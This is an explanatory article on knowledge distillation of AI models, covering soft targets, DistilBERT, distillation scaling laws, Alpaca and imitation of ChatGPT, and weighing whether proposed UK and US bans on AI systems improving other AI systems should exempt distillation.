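# Distillation into smaller AI models and its exemption from bans on AI-trained AI

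## Why a ban on AI-trained AI must decide about distillation

Distillation trains one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it takes less memory and costs less to run. Often its developers want only a cheaper version of what the teacher already does, and distillation with that aim is compression distillation. Campaigners and some legislators in Britain and the United States want to ban, or at least monitor, AI systems that improve other AI systems, because they fear a run of ever stronger models that nobody can control. Read literally, that description includes a teacher that trains a student, so whoever drafts such a ban has to decide whether it covers distillation.

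### How one model trains another

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model takes in some text and uses those numbers to compute a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the model on existing text, compares the model's predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts each parameter to make the right word slightly more probable. After enough repetitions the model can write prose, answer questions or produce code.

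A model is only part of what a customer uses. Under European law, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a model is at its core a set of weights, and a system is a particular setup that puts those weights to some use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a survey of competing definitions, recounts a Chinese court case in which this difference mattered. The court blamed the developer of an app called AlienChat for obscene output and cleared the underlying model, because components the developer had built around the model had elicited it. A distilled student is a new model with its own parameters, even if the company puts it in the same product under the same name.

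In distillation, the training text comes from a larger model. Suppose a company wants to sort customer letters by topic. It sends 50,000 letters to a large model, stores the reply to each, and trains a small model to give the same replies. The company can store only the answers, the answers with the written reasoning that led to them, or, if it has access to them, the large model's full set of output probabilities (soft targets).

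A little mathematics shows what this training aims at. Write p_T(y|x) for the probability that the teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and p_S(y|x) for the student's. Training on the teacher's answers pushes down the average value of −log p_S(y|x), and over many answers that average works out as

H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_S).

H(p_T) measures the randomness in the teacher's own answers, which changing the student does not affect. KL(p_T ‖ p_S) measures the gap between the two models, and it is zero only when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. Perfect training would therefore make the student match the teacher, though a student with far fewer parameters will generally fall short of that.

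### How the bans are worded

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI that outperforms people across a general range of tasks), published the plan *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan's immediate goal is to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and one of its conditions is that no AIs improve other AIs. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained this condition in October 2024 on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in the episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He argued that AIs that can improve themselves or one another will soon exceed any limits a government sets, faster than people can follow.

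ControlAI did not want to outlaw ordinary software, so it limited the ban to what it calls found systems, which developers arrive at by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them. Miotti also describes these systems as grown. The ban does not cover people improving AIs, handwritten code optimising other handwritten code, or the use of AI to design chips. Miotti gave GPT-4 providing considerable help with the development of GPT-5 as a clear case of what the ban should stop, and he was content to leave edge cases to the courts.

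Distillation meets every part of that definition. Optimisation produces both the teacher and the student, and the teacher's outputs improve the student. But distillation looks very different from Miotti's clear case, in which the older model helps to build a stronger one.

When ControlAI announced the plan online, a reader objected that the condition was either too unpopular to pass or, if softened, too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that the found-systems definition restricts the policy to a very small subset of AI activities. The reply was that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, runs on weights that developers found by optimisation, so the burden remains heavy. This objection is too broad when applied to AI use in general, since a person who drafts a letter with ChatGPT improves no other AI, but it is fair when applied to AI development. The definition distinguishes language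 models from spreadsheets but doesn't distinguish between ways of training a language model.

The same difficulty came up in 2025, in a discussion of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI. One participant defended a red line on self-improvement, arguing that self-improving systems are precursors of superintelligence. A commenter replied that laboratories already use AI to write code, help with hardware design and grade other models, and that even distillation could count as a kind of self-improvement. The commenter added that if the line covered only fully autonomous self-improvement, a laboratory could keep a person in the loop to rubber-stamp the machine's decisions and lose little speed. The commenter proposed instead testing what AI agents can do in long real-world tasks, such as running a small business, and drawing the line at a dangerous score,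 which would apply to a distilled model regardless of its origin.

One form of distillation can fairly be called self-improvement. The newsletter writer Clark quotes a statement from the startup Noeri reporting that a model can become its own teacher and learn from its mistakes. Making a compressed copy of a larger model is different, but the phrase "AIs improving AIs" covers both.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief, has the bluntest wording of ControlAI's later texts. It says that "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems", particularly systems that people did not write directly. The brief would require a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), but its prohibitions also apply below that threshold, so a student model would not be exempt just because it is small. Elsewhere, the brief includes something close to an exemption,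 since developers who build applications on a licensed model would get automatic approval if they do not significantly raise its capabilities. ControlAI evidently accepts that a modification needs less scrutiny if it adds no ability, but the brief does not apply this reasoning to the ban.

A more careful draft reached the UK Parliament on 8 September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Under the bill it would be an offence to pursue automated AI research and development intentionally, and the list of what that includes has an entry for generating or synthesising "data or training signals" in order to improve AI systems. That is a fair description of what a teacher does. But the offence also requires the AI to act with "material autonomy", which has two parts:

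- the AI determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the work;
- no person specified or approved these before each material stage.

Ordinary distillation does not meet this test, because an engineer picks the teacher, the prompts and the training recipe. If an AI agent made those choices unsupervised, the developer of the same student could face up to life imprisonment. The distinction does not depend on what the student can do. The bill's forfeiture rules could also apply to students. After a conviction for developing superintelligence, the court would have to order the surrender of the relevant model weights and any copy or "derivative" of them, and a distilled student may well be a derivative.

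The bill is not close to becoming law. Private members' bills very rarely pass (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government considers the ban the wrong approach. The bill is still worth reading because it is the most developed attempt so far to draft the idea as a statute.

A ban could be worded more narrowly. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* considers an agreement to limit the use of AIs to improve AI algorithms, and calls it a partial ban. Distillation usually runs a known algorithm on new data, so it would fall outside such an agreement. US Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed monitoring instead of a ban. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent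 AI*, their bill would have a federal centre track how far AI systems develop subsequent models autonomously, and let evaluators ask companies how much of that work no human reviewed. Other halt proposals cap the computation used in training, which avoids the question of who made the improvements.

### The argument for an exemption

The process that worries the drafters runs upward. Der Spiegel (2026) gives the standard picture of recursive self-improvement: a model programs a more powerful copy of itself, that copy builds a still more powerful one, and so on. A chain of compressed students runs level at best, and in practice downhill. The case for leaving distillation out of a ban builds on that difference:

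1. The student is no better than its teacher.
2. The teacher already exists.
3. Therefore training the student brings no new ability into the world.
4. Cheaper copies bring benefits: more people can afford them, and some can run them on their own machines.
5. Therefore a ban that aims to stop new abilities from appearing should leave distillation alone.

The training objective supports the claim that the student is no better than its teacher, since the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. Some students do exceed their teachers when developers train them only on answers that pass a check, but the exemption is not meant to cover them. The claim can also fail because developers seldom train a student from scratch. If the starting model already knows more chemistry than the teacher, and the teacher is better at planning, the student may combine the two strengths and do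 what neither model could do alone. The claim is safe only where the starting model is weaker than the teacher in every ability, and a regulator would have to check each one.

The teacher always exists before the student, but the public may not have access to it. Whitesides's office points out that the most advanced systems at the largest laboratories are not always the ones the public sees. If a company uses the teacher only internally, publicly releasing a student would give people outside the company their first access to the abilities the student learned from it.

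The conclusion that distillation adds "no new ability in the world" therefore depends on measuring the world's ability by its best model. A proposal on the programmer Willison's weblog (2026) takes this measure to an extreme. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI (the frontier being the highest level any existing model has reached), while everyone else would have access to it. This is supposed to keep the frontier fixed by definition, but it would not stay fixed for long, because a laboratory in second place could use the top model to catch up and then train something better. Distillation raises a milder form of the same worry. Copying a model does not itself advance the frontier, but it can put a follower in a position to make the next advance.

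### The objection from diffusion

Opponents of an exemption can accept all of this about the frontier and still object, because risk also depends on who holds an ability and at what price. Miotti makes this argument in the same interview, though about the spread of dangerous AI in general and not about distillation. He says that when a technology can cause catastrophe, each additional holder multiplies the downside. In a toy calculation where each holder of the same ability independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the yearly chance that at least one of N holders does so is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 0.1% for one holder, about 1% for ten and about 63% for a thousand.

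He adds that once powerful AI has spread widely, far more invasive surveillance may be the only way to govern it, so anyone who values privacy has a reason to stop the spread early.

It also matters who benefits from distillation. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Congress and several federal agencies help companies counter adversarial distillation, which is distillation from another developer's model without permission. IFP lists this among the measures to extend the US lead in AI and so allow more time to manage the automation of AI research. On that view, a rival's cheap copy does harm even if it is a little worse than the original, because it reduces that time.

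The objection is stronger the more capable the teacher model is. A thousand copies of a letter-sorting model endanger nobody, and Miotti himself limits his argument to sufficiently powerful systems. Diffusion (the spread of an existing ability to more users, cheaper hardware and more developers) also has causes other than distillation, such as falling chip prices and companies publishing their models' weights. A defender of the exemption can reasonably answer that diffusion calls for a law about access, and that a ban on AIs improving AIs is a poor substitute for one. *A Narrow Path* treats the two separately, with the ban in its first phase and non-proliferation in its second. If a government adopted the ban with an exemption for distillation and never reached the second phase, neither rule would cover dangerous student models.

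The dispute is awkward because the low cost of distillation is both the benefit cited for the exemption and the danger cited against it.

### Three meanings of growth

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "improve", which can refer to three different quantities.

A student's growth is the difference between what it could do before training and what it can do afterwards. Every successful distillation produces some growth. ControlAI's UK bill uses this measure for certain dangerous skills, including hacking and manipulating people. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in these skills, and an improvement is material if it meaningfully increases "the AI system's capacity" in the skill. This compares the system with its own earlier state, so a student that learns hacking from its teacher has improved, even if other systems have long had that ability.

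The frontier grows when the best existing model gets better at something. The argument for exempting distillation is only about this growth. Under this argument, distillation counts as capability transfer, which gives a model an ability that another model already has, rather than capability growth, which produces an ability that no model had before.

The total work AI can do grows as the cost per task falls. A data centre with a computing budget of C and a cost of c per task can complete C/c tasks. Suppose a student model costs a tenth as much per task as its teacher and succeeds at nine out of ten tasks the teacher would complete. The data centre can then complete nine times as many tasks on the same budget, even though no model has become more capable.

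Distillation can also speed up frontier development. Whitesides's office observes that the largest laboratories increasingly use their own systems to run experiments and write code. If cheap distilled models can take over part of that work, a laboratory can run more experiments on the same budget, and its next frontier model may arrive sooner, even though each distilled model is worse than its teacher.

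## DistilBERT: copying a model's output probabilities

The argument for an exemption starts with the claim that a student is no better than its teacher. DistilBERT, a small language model that the company Hugging Face released in 2019, is probably the best case for that claim. Its developers wanted a version of an existing model that needed less computing power, had full access to the original, and published scores for both on the same tests.

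### Where the method came from

Researchers used to get better predictions by training many models on the same data and averaging their outputs. Running such a group, called an ensemble, takes a lot of computation because every query has to go through every model. In 2006 Rich Caruana and his collaborators trained a single small model to reproduce what an ensemble had learned. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generalised the technique and named it distillation.

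Vinyals described the motivation in Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*. Ordinary training penalized all wrong answers equally, so mistaking a dog for a fox counted as much as mistaking it for a pizza. The team suspected that a large model's probabilities contained information about which mistakes were less bad, and Hinton called this information "dark knowledge". A conference rejected the paper, which has since received more than 25,000 citations.

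### Soft targets and temperature

A model that chooses between answers first computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of answer i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher model receives a photograph of a dog and computes logits of 4 for dog, 2 for fox and 0 for pizza.

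| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Ordinary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Fox | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Pizza | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0 |

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. The ordinary label for a picture of a dog gives only the correct class, but the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities (the soft targets) that the animal looks much more like a fox than a pizza.

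Student A has the same logits as the teacher, while student B has logits of 4 for dog, 0 for fox and 2 for pizza. The ordinary loss, −log p(dog), is 0.14 for both, so it doesn't penalise B for giving pizza a higher probability than fox. The distillation loss is −Σ t_i log s_i, where t_i and s_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the same temperature. At T = 2 it is 0.83 for A and 0.99 for B, so training on it moves B towards A.

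Temperature matters most when the teacher is nearly certain. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. The first probability is a thousand times the second, but both are too small to have much effect on the loss. At T = 20, ignoring the other seven digits, the same teacher would assign about 0.54 to the 2, 0.27 to the 3 and 0.19 to the 7, and the student can learn from these larger probabilities.

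Where the right answers are known, the developers usually add the ordinary loss:

L = w · T² · L_soft + (1 − w) · L_ordinary

The weight w sets the balance between the two losses, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the ordinary loss. The soft-target loss is multiplied by T² because the adjustments it produces shrink roughly as 1/T². Without this factor, raising the temperature would also shift the balance towards the ordinary labels. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

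This mix slightly weakens the case for the exemption. A student minimizes L_soft by matching its teacher exactly, but it can lower L_ordinary by being right where the teacher is wrong. Hinton and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a small student can't match the soft targets exactly, so its errors may as well lean towards the correct answer.

In their first test, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one parameter that made the student choose "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

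The speech recognition experiment in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" complicates the claim that a student is no better than its teacher. A single model classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and averaging the predictions of ten models of the same design raised this to 61.1%. A student the size of one of those models, trained to copy the ensemble, reached 60.8%. It did not beat the ensemble, but it did beat the ordinary single model. A developer who distils several existing models into one might end up with a student that beats each of them.

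Researchers are still developing probability matching for language models. *WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists seven existing formulas for measuring the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and adds one that treats "sofa" and "couch" as closer than "sofa" and "apple". Its set-up requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share. Developers who have only a model's text must train on that text instead, as Alpaca's developers did.

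### Building DistilBERT

Google researchers introduced the language model BERT in 2018. It learned by filling in words hidden from a passage, and Google soon used it to help interpret web searches, but it was large and needed a lot of computing power to run. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) set out to make a smaller model that developers could still adapt to many tasks.

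DistilBERT keeps BERT's general design but has half as many layers, the successive stages of calculation through which the text passes. The team found that making each layer narrower instead saved less computing time for the same number of parameters. Because DistilBERT's layers had the same dimensions as BERT's, the team could also start its training from a copy of every second layer of BERT.

They then trained the student on BERT's original corpus, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, with a loss made of three terms:

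- the distillation loss, which pulls the student's probabilities for a hidden word towards BERT's;
- the ordinary loss, which rewards the student for the word that was really there;
- a cosine loss, which pulls the student's internal representation of the text into the same direction as BERT's.

Sanh and colleagues illustrate the first term with the missing word in "the beginning of a beautiful ___". BERT gives the highest probabilities to "day" and "life", followed by a long tail of words that includes "future", "story" and "world". All of these are reasonable, but an ordinary label would count only one as correct.

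DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It took 410 seconds to complete one test on an ordinary processor, while BERT took 668. Sanh and colleagues describe this as 60% faster, which means the running time fell by about 39%. On an iPhone 7 Plus, DistilBERT was 71% faster than BERT.

The DistilBERT paper also reports how removing each part of the training changed the average score on GLUE, a set of nine tests of English comprehension. Without the distillation loss the average fell by 2.96 points, without the cosine loss by 1.46, and without the ordinary loss by only 0.31. The largest drop, 3.69 points, came from starting the student with random parameters instead of BERT's layers. DistilBERT's performance therefore depended heavily on its teacher's probabilities and the layers it copied from BERT, and very little on the correct answers in the text.

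### What the average score hides

The best-known figure about DistilBERT is that it retains 97% of BERT's performance. This is DistilBERT's score divided by BERT's (77.0 / 79.5 ≈ 0.97). The ratio varies a lot between individual tests.

| Test | BERT | DistilBERT | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is this film review positive?) | 92.7 | 91.3 | 98% |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 56.3 | 51.3 | 91% |
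| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 69.3 | 59.9 | 86% |
| WNLI (what does this pronoun refer to?) | 53.5 | 56.3 | 105% |
| Average of all nine tests | 79.5 | 77.0 | 97% |

DistilBERT's drop on RTE is worse than it looks, because the task has two possible answers and guessing scores about 50. BERT scores 19.3 points above that and DistilBERT 9.9, so the student kept only about half of its teacher's advantage over guessing.

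WNLI seems to contradict the claim that a student is no better than its teacher, but I would not put any weight on it.

 ELMo, an older and weaker model, also scores exactly 56.3, so both models may simply be giving the more common of two answers.

Such an average can also hide the complete loss of an ability. Dividing the student's average by the teacher's weights each test in proportion to the teacher's score on it, so the tests on which the teacher was weak count least. If a teacher scores 90 on each of nine tests and 30 on a tenth, and the student matches it on the nine but scores zero on the tenth, the retention ratio is 810 / 840, or 96%, almost the same as DistilBERT's.

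The average can also hide a gain. The exemption requires a retention ratio of at most 100% on every ability that matters, and a model that averages 97% overall could still reach 110% on one of them.

More recent work confirms that the losses are uneven. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed twelve public models by deleting parameters or storing them less precisely, then measured mathematics, code and question answering separately. The ability that declined most differed from model to model.

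Careless distillation can apparently destroy abilities that the student already had. In one set of experiments, three students trained on a small set of teacher answers, repeated about twelve times, all got worse at question answering than they had been before distillation. For the largest, the loss rose by 4.85 per token, so its typical probability for the right token fell by a factor of more than 100. With nine times as much varied material and the same amount of training, all three improved.

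### What limits a student

DistilBERT is one student with one teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained a large number of pairs, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They used soft targets alone, at T = 1. The formula has these variables:

- N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its distillation training;
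- L_T is the teacher's loss on real text, where lower is better;
- L_S is the student's loss on the same text;
- L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on D_S tokens.

The formula is

L_S = L_T + G · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

G = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

and the remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the results. The bracket in the first line shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a very capable student ends up with its teacher's loss. The second term is never negative, which means that the formula itself doesn't allow a student to beat its teacher. Some students in the experiments did so anyway. They were larger than their teachers, and the advantage disappeared once they had trained on enough of the teacher's output.

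The factor G describes the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher beyond a certain point makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which a task has separate components and each learner has limited capacity to divide among them.

Suppose the task has four components, each with a correct value of 1, and the student can represent only the first two. The budget caps the sum of the squared values at 2. A teacher that can represent only the same two components sets both to 1, and the student copies them perfectly. Both models have an error of √2, or about 1.41, from the two components they miss. A teacher that can represent all four has to spread its budget, so it sets each to about 0.71, and its error falls to 0.59. But the student's error rises to 1.47, because it copies the values of 0.71 for the first two components, which the teacher lowered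 to make room for the two that the student can't represent.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case. In their data, a teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with a lot of training can be as hard to copy as a large one.

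The student's size also limits its performance. With unlimited data, a model of a given size approaches the same minimum loss whether it is trained in the ordinary way or distilled from the best possible teacher, though distillation can get it there sooner. This is good evidence for the exemption, at least for abilities that improve as this loss falls. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because most of these models scored close to random guessing on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

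### Counting the teacher's cost

Whether distillation saves computation depends on who pays for the teacher. If F(N) is the number of operations a model with N parameters needs to process one token, the total is roughly

3F(N_S)·D_S + F(N_T)·D_S + 3F(N_T)·D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The three terms are the cost of training the student, of running the teacher to produce the soft targets, and of training the teacher in the first place.

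Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion. With the common approximation F(N) ≈ 2N, training the student takes 0.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 2 × 10²¹, and training the teacher takes 12 × 10²¹. The student's own training is about 4% of the total. Anyone drafting a halt proposal that caps training compute has to decide which of these terms count toward the student's compute.

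Busbridge and colleagues found that when the compute used to train the teacher is counted, ordinary training produces a student at least as good with the same total compute. Distillation produces a better student when the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a certain amount of student training, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up.

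DistilBERT met both conditions. BERT already existed, and training the student took eight graphics processors about 90 hours. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT that other researchers trained without distillation, took 1,024 processors for a day, or about 34 times as many processor-hours. Most of the saving comes from the computation someone else had already used to train the teacher, so a developer without access to a good teacher would not get it.

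### Students that beat their teachers

Two studies from 2026 revise this account. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers that differed in size and amount of training. Unlike Busbridge and colleagues, they mixed soft targets with the ordinary loss and searched for the best mix for each teacher.

Most of the teachers helped, including some that were both smaller and less trained than the student. The most thoroughly trained teacher of the student's own size improved the student's results on 15 tests by an average of 4.3%, compared with 2.8% for an equally trained teacher with 8 billion parameters. The larger teacher had the lower loss, so loss alone is a poor guide to how much a teacher will help on such tests, though it remained a good guide for text resembling the training data.

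These percentages compare the student with an identical model that had no teacher. That model averaged 40.1% on the tests, so a 2.8% improvement takes the student to roughly 41%, still far below the strongest teacher's 46.6%. In this ordinary case of compression, the claim behind the exemption holds.

Another of the 8-billion-parameter teachers was trained on only 10 billion tokens. It averaged 39.4%, less than the student scored without a teacher, yet the student still gained 0.9% from it. The student therefore finished ahead of a teacher about five times its size. An exemption for any student smaller than its teacher would cover this case, even though the reasoning behind the exemption fails here.

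Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found the same thing in mathematics. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token. The teachers had already been trained on mathematics problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Whenever the student was larger than its teacher, it scored higher after distillation. In the most extreme pair, the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and scored 39.8%, while the student had 14 billion parameters and reached 77.7%.

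The student already scored about 70% when the training began, so most of that 77.7% did not come from the teacher. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the large student also gave better results than any of the weak teachers did. But the student improved, and it finished far above its teacher.

However, the capacity gap reappeared with the smallest student, which peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger teacher scored about 87%, so the student retained about 43% of its teacher's performance, compared with 97% for DistilBERT.

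DistilBERT therefore supports the first premise of the exemption argument, under conditions that a statute would have to specify. The student had a single teacher, which was clearly better than the student at the start, and it learned nearly everything from that teacher. To check those conditions, a regulator would have to test the starting model as well as the teacher and the finished student, because comparing sizes alone would exempt students like Lu and Liu's.

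## Alpaca: imitating a model from its text answers

DistilBERT's developers could read every probability that BERT computed, but companies that sell access to a language model usually return only text. Anyone who wants to copy such a model has to work from its written answers. The simplest method, called sequence-level distillation or imitation, trains the student on those answers as if an expert had written them.

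Text carries much less information than soft targets. If the teacher gives some word a probability of 1%, a student trained on soft targets learns this from a single example, while a student trained on written replies sees the word only about once in a hundred replies. But imitating text doesn't require cooperation from the teacher's owner, and it works even when the two models divide text into different tokens.

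### The Alpaca recipe

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University showed how little this could cost. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described a student of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. They started from LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. The recipe had three steps:

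1. The team took 175 instructions with answers, all written by people for an earlier project called Self-Instruct.
2. Using these as examples, it prompted text-davinci-003 to produce more. This gave 52,000 different instructions with answers and cost less than $500, or about a cent each.
3. It fine-tuned LLaMA on the 52,000 pairs, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

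The famous total of under $600 leaves out what OpenAI and Meta had spent on the two models that the recipe started from.

To evaluate Alpaca, the five student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. The prompts covered uses such as emails, social media and office software. The students preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. With only 179 comparisons, the true preference for Alpaca could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The team acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity, and reported that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has not been the capital since 1974.

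The team also put a demo online, with a content filter and watermarked output, but later took it down, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters and saying the demo had mostly served its purpose. Removing it did little to contain the model, because the recipe and the 52,000 examples were already public. Anyone with a copy of LLaMA could skip the $500 step of generating the examples and rebuild Alpaca for under $100. The team prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms banned using its outputs to develop competing models. Later copiers of commercial models ignored that ban on a much larger scale.

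### Style without knowledge

Alpaca and similar projects persuaded many people in the technology industry that closed models would soon have no advantage over open ones. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that belief two months after Alpaca's release in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data.

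Most of the data came from conversations already posted online, so the team didn't have to pay OpenAI for it. This broad collection had about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. The team also built a narrow dataset of 6,000 short factual questions and answers. ChatGPT generated these from ten examples from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

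Seventy-one crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the models trained on the broad collection did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31.

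What the models had learned was how ChatGPT writes:

| Compared with a ChatGPT answer to the same prompt | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens of imitation | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone (GPT-4's judgement) | 57% | 98% | 98% |
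| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, so it shows roughly how similar a perfect copy would look. On most of these measures, the imitation is close to that level.

The crowd workers missed the difference because they mostly lacked the expertise or the time to check the answers. In one example from Gudibande and colleagues, ChatGPT and the imitation both answer a question about two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation's is entirely wrong. A reader who doesn't know the subject can judge only the format and tone. The researchers had also removed coding prompts from the human evaluation because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, which excluded some of the questions that would most easily have exposed a weak model. Using GPT-4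 as the judge didn't solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same trends.

Style probably transfers first because all of the roughly 87,000 examples demonstrate ChatGPT's tone and layout, while any particular fact may appear in one of them or in none. Results from the narrow dataset support this explanation. After training on its 6,000 questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27 on Natural Questions, 7 points above LLaMA and 4 below ChatGPT. So imitation can transfer knowledge, but only where the training questions cover it.

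Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better starting models than from more imitation data. They acknowledged that they had used only the simplest kind of imitation and that other training methods might do better.

### What copying from text transfers now

In plain imitation, the student trains only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation fixes this known weakness by training the student on answers it generates itself, but scoring those answers normally requires the teacher's probabilities.

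*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need the teacher's probabilities. It trains a third model, the discriminator, to score the teacher's answers higher than the student's. The discriminator's loss is −log σ(D_T − D_S), where D_T and D_S are its scores for the teacher's and the student's answers to the same prompt, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the teacher's is higher by 3. The student is rewarded for raising D_S, so it learns to write answers that the discriminator scores as highly as the teacher's.

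The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o graded the answers. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7, but it had scored 50.0 before any distillation. Its final score is therefore weak evidence of a complete copy, because the test has very little room to show a difference in ability between GPT-5-Chat and an ordinary open model. The study also found that the student trained by plain imitation shared more phrases with the teacher than the on-policy student did, but got a lower grade.

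Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, later tested this kind of training on problems with definite answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on GPT-5-Chat's answers to general conversation prompts, only 3.4% of which involved mathematics, and then gave it 500 mathematics problems.

| Training | Grade for chat answers | Mathematics problems solved |
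|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 46.4% |
| Plain imitation | 45.4 | 39.8% |
| Discriminator | 46.1 | 44.0% |
| Improved discriminator | 47.4 | 49.6% |

With plain imitation, the student's answers looked better but its mathematics got worse, much as in 2023. The original discriminator method had the same problem to a lesser degree. Cui and colleagues attribute this partly to the scores, because a discriminator that learns only to separate teacher from student may give all of the student's attempts at a prompt nearly the same score, so the scores don't identify the best attempt. Their improved version spreads the scores out, and the student trained with it improved in mathematics, though only by about three points.

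Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are a more demanding test. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter student ask the teacher for advice in plain language while it worked. If the student succeeded, they kept the transcript and had the student try the same task alone. A second copy of the student, which could read the transcript, used its own probabilities to score every word of the solo attempt, so the teacher supplied only text. Training also rewarded the student for completing tasks.

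The results below are for the student working without advice. The last column is the student's gain divided by the original distance between student and teacher.

| Type of task | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual (such as building web pages) | 36.0 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 85% |
| Shop | 77.3 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 66% |
| General | 39.8 | 66.4 | 91.4 | 52% |
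| Automated research | 46.1 | 55.5 | 83.6 | 25% |
| Coding | 27.3 | 36.7 | 78.1 | 19% |
| Average | 45.3 | 59.8 | 80.7 | 41% |

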